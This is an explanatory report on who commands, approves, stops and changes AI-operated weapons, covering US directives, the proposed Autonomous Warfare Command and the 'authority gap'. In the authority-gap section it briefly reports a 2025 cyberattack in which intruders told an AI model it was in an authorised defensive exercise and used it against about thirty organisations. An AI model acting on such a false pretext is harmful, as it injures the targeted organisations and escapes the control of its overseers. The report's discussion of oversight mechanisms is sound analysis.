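# Human command authority and control over AI-operated weapons and security systems

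## What does commanding an AI-operated weapon involve?

Human command authority over AI-operated weapons is the power of particular people to deploy these weapons, limit what they may attack, and stop them. Commanders have long held such powers over soldiers and guns. But some weapons can now find and attack a target on their own once someone switches them on, which makes it harder to tell who holds which power at a given moment. Police forces and border agencies face the same difficulty with AI-operated security systems, meaning armed or coercive equipment whose sensing, movement or use of force depends partly on software.

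### Weapons, commanders and operators

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage (that is, attack) targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific target groups that a person has already selected. Both definitions follow the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in American forces. Because the target group must be specific, an operator may assign a semi-autonomous weapon a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a weapon that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

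Autonomy in this sense does not require AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, and the pilot of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets. Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) lists the Phalanx naval gun and Israel's Harpy, a munition that searches for radar transmitters, among the systems that carry out an attack without operator input. Newer equipment can be hard to classify. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) treats it as an autonomous weapon, but a person can still choose the target and fire when aiming is automatic.

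Much of the public debate instead describes human control in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon waits until a person approves each target or target group. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it, and with a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it after activation. The same machine can run in more than one of these ways. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on every attack, which puts the human in the loop.

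Deveraux (2026) objects to the labels altogether in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph. He argues that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. For him, the only question is where one starts drawing the loop. He is right that the labels describe the last seconds of a strike and leave out the planning, but they are still useful for describing those seconds.

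In a fictional example, a colonel who commands a base sends up 50 armed drones to guard it from 22:00 to 04:00. They may attack only uncrewed aircraft within five kilometres of the fence. A sergeant watches the drones from a console.

The colonel is the commander, who has the legal authority to order the use of force and set its limits. The sergeant is the operator, who activates, supervises, redirects or stops the system from the controls. Both belong to a chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates through which orders pass and responsibility is assigned. The colonel also has operational control of the drones, so she may assign them tasks and direct their use. The company that built them and the school that trained the sergeant have no such authority. Her order is an authorisation, a human decision that permits the system to use force within stated limits of target, area and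 time.

The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes a commander who delegates only control to a machine and keeps command, and with it the legal and ethical responsibility for whatever the unit does.

### Five powers

A soldier on guard with a rifle gets the order to stand there from somebody else. After that almost everything is up to him. He picks out the target, checks it against his orders, fires and stops firing, and no engineer can alter the rifle overnight. An AI-operated system spreads the same work over several people and several moments. Five powers are worth keeping apart:

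1. deciding to deploy the system
2. setting its targets and limits
3. approving an attack
4. stopping it
5. changing the software, or the credentials that give people access to it

Even with one small piloted drone, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people, according to CSIS. They include a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

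Commanders at almost any level can make the decision to deploy. Deveraux proposes that brigade or even battalion commanders should authorize the use of less controversial autonomous weapons, while divisions or joint task forces keep authority over those that fly deep into enemy territory. The colonel's order also depends on an earlier decision to let the force own such a weapon. The 2023 directive requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attack by incoming objects, so the colonel's drones could probably skip that review, provided they could not also attack people.

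Limits matter more for an AI-operated weapon than for a rifleman, because nobody may be there to interpret them later. In an essay summarised in Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, the retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan argue that commanders will have to write geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions into the system beforehand. With 50 drones, another layer of software coordinates them and assigns each one a target. CSIS argues that targets are increasingly chosen in this layer, and wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it. On that view, the engineer who tunes the assignment rules helps choose targets, whether or not the commander knows it.

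Approval is the power that changes most with the mode of operation. If the colonel keeps the sergeant in the loop, he approves each attack. If she puts him on the loop, her launch order is the only approval, and it covers a class of targets that neither has yet seen. Some cases fall between the two. If the sergeant approves an attack on a group of eight incoming drones and the group scatters before his own drones arrive, it is unclear whether he has also approved a search for each of the eight. Just Security raises the same question about a tank formation that breaks up while a swarm is on its way, and finds no clear answer in the Pentagon's definitions.

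Stopping the system requires both the authority to stop it and a working control. The Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator intervene and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. The colonel or her superiors may order a halt, but the order has no effect until someone at a console receives it and sends a signal that reaches the drones.

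People outside the operational chain of command often control a weapon's software and credentials. An engineer with administrator access could in principle widen the target list, disable the stop command or lock the sergeant out of his console, even from another country. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 hold development teams accountable for code they write with AI help and require a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Units in the field also have some of this control, because modern software is easy to modify. If a US Army unit substantially changes a weapon's intended use or effects, the weapon's legal review is no longer valid and it needs a new one, according to Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

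### One night at the base

The table follows the five powers through the colonel's six hours. "In" and "on" refer to the two ways she can use the sergeant.

| Power | Before launch | During the mission | Radio link down | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Colonel | Colonel can recall the drones or add more | Nobody can recall them | Colonel needs a fresh authorisation to fly again |
| Set targets and limits | Colonel, with her staff | Colonel; the sergeant enters any change | Nobody; the last limits received still apply | Colonel and staff revise them |
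| Approve an attack | Colonel chooses "in" or "on" | In: sergeant. On: nobody, attack by attack | In: nobody, so no new attacks. On: nobody, and attacks continue if the settings allow | Colonel answers for the attacks made |
| Stop | Colonel can cancel the launch | Sergeant, on his own judgment or on orders | Nobody; only preset conditions end the mission | Colonel or her superiors can ground the drones |
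| Change software or credentials | Engineers with access | Engineers, if the drones accept remote updates | Nobody can reach the drones in flight; engineers can still alter the ground system | Engineers, subject to testing and review |

The radio column shows that the colonel must decide before 22:00 what the drones will do if the signal drops. She can have them fly home, hover without firing, or carry on within their limits until 04:00. She cannot change her mind once the link is gone. The 2023 directive requires a system that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to break it off or obtain further operator input. Deveraux takes this to mean that a weapon without guidance must return to base or destroy itself. The text does not go that far, and a drone can lose its radio link while still within the permitted time and area, so the directive leaves the colonel more room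 than Deveraux's reading allows.

Most drones now in use need a link to their operators to fly, and CSIS describes them as falling from the sky or drifting off course without it. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens while they still had a signal. According to Just Security, the drones that struck Russian airfields could adjust their flight path, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate even after losing that signal.

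If a drone hits a civilian helicopter, the colonel who used it remains legally responsible. But accountability becomes less clear once software selects the target, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and the engineers, the manufacturer and the state might all be held accountable. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes dividing oversight among the designers who encode the system's basic logic, the commanders who set the mission's limits and the field supervisors who can override or halt the system. It also calls for a continuous record of what the system did and what its operators entered. Such a record would help show whether the commander set a bad limit, the software misclassified the target or a supervisor reacted too slowly, though it would be less useful to the colonel if only the supplier could read it.

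### The authority gap

A commander can lose the power to stop an attack even when nothing has malfunctioned. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, calls this problem the authority gap in a June 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. The gap is the difference between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system in effect exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

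Speed is the most obvious reason a commander with the authority to stop an attack may be unable to do so. Suppose a drone fires two seconds after detecting an object. The sergeant supervising it needs six seconds to stop it: one for the picture to reach him, four to recognise a helicopter and one to press the button. He is four seconds too late. Several drones reporting at once would delay him further, even if he could watch them all. Oktenli concludes that the commander in such a case is responsible for the consequence of a decision he never made.

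His second cause is the accumulation of small steps that are each permissible. For example, a drone shifts 200 metres east, its neighbour closes the gap, and the software widens a search sector. Together, these steps put a dozen armed drones over a road full of civilian traffic. A supervisor who checks one step at a time will miss the combined result.

The third is deception. Oktenli relies on a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which intruders used an AI model against roughly thirty organisations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Applying this example to weapons is an inference. A drone with a fixed image classifier does not take plain-language instructions, so an enemy could not deceive it in the same way, although false signals can still mislead it.

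As a remedy, Oktenli proposes a separate mechanism, outside the AI system, that checks for permission at the point of action. Before a high-stakes attack, the weapon would wait for a set time and abort if no authorisation came, while low-stakes acts such as moving or gathering data could go ahead. The essay reports no trial of this design on weapons. Defaulting to inaction is also risky in base defence, because an attacking drone at 150 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in ten seconds and may get through to a barracks. Oktenli would address this by varying the rule according to what the weapon is about to hit, but that works only as well as the system can tell a helicopter from a drone.

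Deveraux would probably see less of a gap. In his view, a trained and certified staff that plans a lawful attack has already exercised the necessary judgment by the time the weapon launches, and policy should stop fixating on what an operator can do afterwards. Whether that judgment is enough depends on how much the planners could foresee. They could foresee a good deal if the weapon operates for six hours in a small, closed airspace and attacks only uncrewed aircraft. If the launch order covers a week, a province or a list of targets that includes people, it will apply to many situations that nobody has considered, and someone must be able to intervene in them.

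### Three time limits

The six hours in the example are the life of the authorisation, which is how long the permission to use force lasts. This is easily confused with an operator's shift, which is how long one person stays at the controls, and a commander's term, or command tenure, which is how long one person holds the post.

The sergeants' shifts, the colonel's command and the authorisation for the drones can run independently. Three sergeants might take two hours each during the night, while the colonel might command the base for two years. When the second sergeant takes over at midnight, the authorisation does not restart or lapse. If the colonel handed over her command at 01:00, the drones would stay up unless her successor recalled them or the rules ended the authorisation with her departure. If somebody renews a six-hour authorisation every night without reviewing it, it is effectively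 permanent.

A mission using armed robots can last much longer than one operator's shift. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 under remote control, with a reload every 48 hours. Even with twelve-hour shifts, operating a robot for that long would take 90 shifts.

Each time limit addresses a different danger. Shifts guard against operator fatigue, and an expiry time on the authorisation guards against acting on outdated information about the battlefield. A fixed term for commanders limits the hold one person can build up over a force. Shifts do not address that danger, because a colonel can run a base for ten years even if the sergeant operating the weapon changes every two hours.

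## Who holds control of autonomous weapons in armed forces today?

The colonel who guards her base with armed drones gets her post and her permission to use force from people above her. If she is an American officer at a base in the Middle East, her orders come down one line of authority, and the drones and the trained sergeant come through another. The officers who provide the drones and the sergeant cannot tell her when to launch.

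### Orders and supplies in the United States

Orders pass from the US President, who is commander in chief, to the Secretary of Defense and then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), an article by lawyers who advise defence contractors, counts eleven of these commands. Some cover a region, as Indo-Pacific Command does from the waters off California to India's western border, and others cover a function such as transport. With the secretary's approval, a combatant commander can also set up a lasting "sub-unified" command within their own, such as US Forces Korea.

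The colonel would come under Central Command, which covers the Middle East, probably with a task force headquarters in between. The sergeant is at the bottom of the chain. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the President and passes on orders but commands none of these forces. The President and the secretary are the only civilians in the chain. CSIS's *Form Follows Function* proposes adding deputies with real decision-making authority so that the secretary can leave day-to-day matters to them.

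The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force recruit, train and equip people, and the combatant commanders direct them in operations. Congress built this arrangement in stages. A 1958 act strengthened the Secretary of Defense against rival services, and the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 established the present system of combatant commands, according to the Modern War Institute's *DoD 3.0*. As a result, hardly anyone below the Secretary of Defense can order both the use of a weapon and its purchase. For example, the general who heads the Army cannot order a colonel under a combatant command to launch a drone, and the general who heads Central Command cannot order the Army to buy more drones.

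The services still have a good deal of influence over what happens in the field because they decide which units exist. The Army had an experimental drone battalion of 600 soldiers in its 173rd Airborne Brigade, according to The Vanguard USA's *LaNeve Nominated Army Chief of Staff, Evans as Vice Chief* (2026), but has since decided to turn it back into conventional infantry. Members of both parties in Congress demanded an explanation in September 2026, and the Army's chief technology officer replied that the battalion was always temporary, as MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push* reports. In October the Army combined several of its research and experimentation bodies into a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which develops and tests equipment but does not direct it in battle.

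### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), a headquarters that would bring orders and supplies closer together. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

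Combatant commanders normally direct forces that others have recruited, paid and equipped. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that service-like authorities would also give the new commander control over people, money and purchasing. According to a summary by the retired Australian general Ryan (2026), the two-page memorandum that followed the speech promises the command its own manpower, budget and acquisition authorities, along with dedicated careers for officers and enlisted personnel. It also assigns the command to support the existing regional commands. Hegseth said in October that each service will set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). In other combatant commands, a component is the headquarters through which one service provides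 its share of the forces.

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, which does not exist yet. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who has developed uncrewed systems for special operations. Both report directly to Hegseth. West handles risk, resources and scale, while Strasiser deals with how the equipment works in combat.

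In April 2026 Hegseth promised Congress a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, which would have reported to a parent command. Inside Government Contracts named Special Operations Command as the most likely parent. It houses the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office behind the Pentagon's drone programme. The plan soon grew into a full combatant command, AutoWarCom, which would report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

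The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile drafted a similar proposal. Section 917 of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which it sent to the full Senate on 15 June, would allow a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM), also with a four-star head. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the committee's summary speaks of "permitting the establishment" of the command, so the Pentagon could choose not to create it.

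RASCOM's powers look narrower than those Hegseth wants. The committee would give it special authority over testing and evaluation, and limited authority to experiment and buy directly from the market. Hegseth's version adds its own budget, manpower and career paths, which would make it closer to a small military service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that, according to congressional officials, Ukraine's and Russia's drone forces partly inspired the Senate's command. The proposal also drew on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems within two years. One official said Replicator had raised the problem of how to turn such systems into coherent forces and deliver them to combatant commanders. The committee also considered creating a new service or leaving the matter to existing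 ones, but chose a command after what an official called a long and spirited debate.

### Who would direct the drones in combat?

Present evidence suggests that AutoWarCom would centralize procurement, training and doctrine much more than operational control. The memorandum gives it a support role, and Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, describes a command for "building and providing" autonomous capabilities across the military. If this holds, the colonel would get her drones, and perhaps the sergeant's training course, from AutoWarCom, while her launch authority would come from Central Command.

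Some of the official language is looser, and a headquarters could use it to claim many missions. The mission approved in November includes leading the department "in autonomous warfare" and delivering "persistent combat power", and Hegseth said at Quantico that he would "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

Special Operations Command can already both prepare forces and command them in operations. It trains its own forces and buys much of their specialised equipment, but federal law places a special operations mission under the regional commander unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. The same clause would suit AutoWarCom. Under its exception, the secretary could send armed drones into any region under the command of the general who had built the force, trained its crews and chosen its software.

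The think tank SCSP has proposed another design, in which a Digital Command would run operations and a separate Digital Warfare Corps, in effect a new service, would staff it. According to an article on a George Washington University site, SCSP vice president Ylber Bajraktari compared this with the Space Force, which provides forces, and Space Command, which uses them, though he called the analogy imperfect.

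A regional commander has also created his own autonomous force. In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, ordered the creation of an autonomous warfare command for Latin America and the Caribbean, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the new command would "employ" autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed platforms, which is an operating role under Donovan's authority. If AutoWarCom supplied the drones and Donovan's command flew them, the old division of roles would remain almost unchanged.

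Critics of the Senate's version include David Deptula, who leads the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies. He wrote that a combatant command for these systems would make them less responsive to the commanders who need them and open a "seam in command and control" for an enemy to exploit. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute argues that central control is a poor fit because many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment. Both arguments appear in an article that Common Dreams republished, with a note that weapons contractors help fund Deptula's institute. The Air & Space Forces Association warned the Senate committee in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that Section 917 would greatly complicate the development of these systems. The association speaks for supporters of the Air Force, which stands to lose programmes to any new command.

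Deptula's objection is strongest if AutoWarCom keeps control of its drones while another commander fights the battle. If the drones pass to the regional commander, as the support role implies, the main risks are slow deliveries and late updates. Hegseth has also promised to push decisions and money closer to frontline units, which is the opposite of what Deptula and Carr fear, but a four-star headquarters with its own budget may not do that. In the article that Common Dreams republished, Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, says that RASCOM would face the usual incentives to expand its mission, and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute expects it to act as a sales team for robots.

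Even a command that never orders a strike could gain power over software and credentials. If AutoWarCom bought one program to coordinate drones in every region, the engineers who tuned it would influence how swarms from Korea to the Caribbean divide up their targets. Central Command could refuse to launch, but it might be unable to change the program. This is an inference from the planned buying powers, and it depends on who may approve updates, which matters more for concentration of control than the commander's rank.

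### Money, Congress and missing details

The Pentagon has continued with its plans since the announcement, though Congress has been less forthcoming. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that West and Strasiser set deadlines on 30 November. The services were to receive directions on robotics careers by 4 December. Talks with Congress about acquisition and service-like authorities were due by the end of December, and the Pentagon would send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The target for 1 October 2027 is "initial operational capability", the point at which a military body can begin work, usually well short of full strength.

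By early December, support for the command in the annual defence bill looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Negotiators had been working on a final text that both chambers could accept, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Following the November elections, Democrats take control of both chambers in January. If the Pentagon uses all the time it has allowed itself, its nominee will need confirmation from a Senate that the President's party no longer controls.

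Funding is a separate obstacle. AutoWarCom's start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by simple majority, but *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt. The Pentagon also planned to use reconciliation for nearly all of the roughly $54 billion it requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $226 million. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that the $350 billion defence package "is not going to happen", though he thought a version of around $100 billion had better prospects (*HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*, Defense Daily).

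If Congress passes no legislation, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", but he can delegate only those he already has. Vincent reports that a new unified command needs authorisation by statute, but existing law (Title 10 of the US Code) lets the President establish combatant commands through the secretary. Creating the headquarters may therefore be easier than giving it powers that other commands lack. Without action by Congress, AutoWarCom could end up as a coordinating office with a four-star general and borrowed staff.

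Congress can decide who directs a force as well as who pays for it. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its bill would block any change in wartime operational control over the Combined Forces Command, the joint US and South Korean headquarters, until the secretary certifies that the change serves the national interest. Congress could pass a similar clause on armed drones.

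After Hegseth's speech, it was unclear how the command would be structured, who would lead it and how it would work with each service's existing autonomy programmes. The November memo set a date for choosing the leader. What the command can do depends on its structure and its relationship with those programmes, because a component headquarters might have its own combat drone units or only send liaison officers.

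### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia have had dedicated drone forces for longer. China's chain of command is built around a party commission. The table lists separately who orders operations, who provides the force, and who works the controls.

| Country | Who commands operations | Who supplies the force | Who operates the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President, Secretary of Defense, combatant commanders | The services; AutoWarCom too, if it is set up | Crews in units under a combatant commander |
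| Ukraine | President, commander-in-chief of the armed forces, General Staff | Defence ministry, volunteers and the forces' own workshops | Crews of the Unmanned Systems Forces and of ordinary brigades |
| Russia | President, defence minister, General Staff | Defence ministry, with help from volunteers and regional governments | Crews of the Unmanned Systems Forces and of other units |
| China | Central Military Commission, then theatre commands | The services and the commission's equipment department | Crews in service units under theatre commands |

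Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024 as a separate military branch. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, complained in September 2026 that a drone can be out of date before its purchase is complete. Ryan describes the forces as an institution that develops and adapts drones and carries out long-range strikes. Brovdi can therefore change equipment, training and tactics together, much as Hegseth wants his general to do. Brovdi also sends crews into battle, which Hegseth's general may not do.

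He does not command all of Ukraine's drones, though. Ordinary Ukrainian brigades fly large numbers of them under their own commanders. The Security Service of Ukraine, which answers to the president, ran Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields. Three organisations can therefore send drones against Russian targets without sharing a commander below the very top. This limits how much control any one officer gathers, but makes coordination somewhat harder.

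Russia set up its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2025. Much of its drone war is run by the commanders of the troop groupings fighting in Ukraine, under the General Staff, and by Rubikon, a defence ministry centre that develops drone tactics and sends crews to the front. Russia has disclosed little about how the new branch divides authority with these bodies, so the branch's existence is weak evidence that Russia has put its drones under a single operational commander.

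In China the Central Military Commission heads the armed forces. It belongs in practice to the Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, chairs it. Since reforms in 2016, five theatre commands have run operations, while the army, navy, air force and other services build and train the units. The theatre commands and the services both report to the commission, and since 2023 the party has expelled or investigated most of the generals who sat on it with Xi. A theatre commander who doubted an order to launch autonomous weapons would have few independent superiors to turn to. The United States has a similar formal division between combatant commands and services, and both report to the Secretary of Defense, but Congress controls his budget and the Senate must confirm his four-star commanders.

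A separate drone branch is thus a poor indicator of how concentrated control is. China concentrates authority over its whole military, whatever weapons a unit carries. Ukraine has a powerful drone branch, but it also has many other drone users.

### AI and the choice of targets

In the US military, commanders choose what to attack through a process called joint targeting. The 2018 edition of the doctrine, the most recent one open to the public, sets out a cycle of six steps:

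1. the commander states the objectives
2. the staff identify and rank targets
3. planners match weapons to them
4. the commander decides and assigns forces
5. units carry out the attack
6. analysts assess the result

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

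How much control this would take from commanders depends on the action. If the software spots a launcher and adds it to a list of proposed targets, it has initiated an action, but the commander still decides at the fourth step. Sending a drone for a closer look goes a little further. If the software opens fire while the sergeant watches, he has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The passages Bloomberg quotes do not distinguish between these cases.

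The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". An official said that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The reply describes current practice, so it can be true even if the chapter is right about the future. The claim about targets holds only if "AI technologies" excludes older automatic defences such as the Phalanx naval gun, which can select and fire at targets on its own.

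Doctrine sets out how commanders should plan and fight. It does not approve weapons, and the 2023 directive's reviews still apply. But staffs train on doctrine, and officers taught that AI will start actions may be more willing to accept weapons that work that way. On the same day as Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

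The new edition also warns that the military must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tool they use, commanders "are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their operational area, and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. Timing will be the hardest of these responsibilities to meet if software starts the action. The colonel can set the hours when her drones may attack, but once the sergeant is only monitoring, neither of them chooses the moment of attack. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them, so for now the colonel has to rely on the law of war and weapons policy for her limits.

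## What do law and policy require of the chain of command?

American policy on autonomous weapons places most duties on the people who design, test and approve the weapons, and only a few on officers such as the colonel. The Department of Defense's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

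The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, takes the phrase to mean broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. On this reading, the colonel has done her part once she has thought carefully about her launch order, even if the sergeant then only watches. The right amount of judgment also varies. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input during the fight than a munition that circles over a city, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani.

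Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the current edition kept the ambiguous phrase from the 2012 original instead of clarifying it. The vague wording is useful because a rule requiring a person to approve every attack would exclude the Phalanx naval gun, which has to fire faster than a sailor can decide. But it is hard to tell what a commander would have to do to break the current rule.

The directive's narrower demands would be easier for an inspector to check. The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. They must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require that people be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

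The colonel and the sergeant, like anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon, must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire).

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the senior review before development. In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

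The directive exempts the defence of staffed bases, semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that act only against equipment. Programme staff have to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption.

The officials judge a type of weapon and its intended use, but none of them sees the colonel's order for a particular night or is in her chain of command. The directive also does not apply outside the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the United States had no government-wide policy covering police or border agencies.

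### The revision that the President ordered

The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days, until 3 September, for an update. It also orders a review every year. The update must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still carried the January 2023 version on 13 August, and no news of a replacement has surfaced since. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

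The memorandum would let the secretary drop the judgment rule, because the phrase "human judgment" does not occur in it. It calls for controllable AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A sergeant who watches 50 drones and can recall them would meet that standard, even if nobody judged individual attacks. But the current directive probably allows the same arrangement, so dropping the rule might make little difference in practice.

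The memorandum also defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a literal reading, an officer who passes on an order with an unlawful aim is acting outside the chain of command. But a soldier could not enforce this reading in court, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

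### What developers do in practice

Little public evidence shows how closely people follow these policies. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It surveyed ten officials who work on them, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches developers about the tenets received permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

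Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as a memo, not an instruction. But they carry more weight than that for autonomous weapons, because the 2023 directive requires these weapons to be consistent with the plan the Pentagon wrote to carry out the memo.

The survey covers few projects, some of them at an early stage, and relies on officials' descriptions of their own work, so it cannot show how often weapons break the directive. The ten also include tools that process surveillance or support decisions rather than attack. The answers on monitoring still matter for the chain of command, because if an update makes the colonel's drones more likely to fire at helicopters, she needs somebody to notice and tell her before the next launch. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and on the duties of the office in charge but had not carried them out by 22 October.

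### Two bills in the Senate

Congress could write the judgment rule into law, which would prevent the secretary from changing it alone. Several senators introduced bills on military AI in June 2026, including one meant to settle who is accountable for an attack.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* on 8 June. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets. For each attack or class of attacks, the Pentagon would have to identify a "designated commander" who is accountable under military and international law, however much the AI contributed. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force.

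The secretary would also have 90 days to write rules that give these weapons the same chain of command as ordinary operations. The rules would stop the Pentagon from commanding AI weapons through a special channel, such as a direct line from Washington to a drone swarm, unless it commanded other weapons that way too. Each system would have to keep records of its targeting data, its decision logic, and the actions of the operators and the designated commander, in enough detail for a later review.

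The bill's weak point is that it defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command who exercises "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. The officers above the colonel also have operational authority over her drones. The President and the secretary are civilians, so the highest-ranking officer is the four-star head of Central Command. He would be the designated commander when one of her drones shoots down a stray quadcopter, and for every other AI-assisted attack from Egypt to Kazakhstan. The word "administrative" arguably adds a second candidate of the same rank, the general who heads the Army, because the Army supplied the drones.

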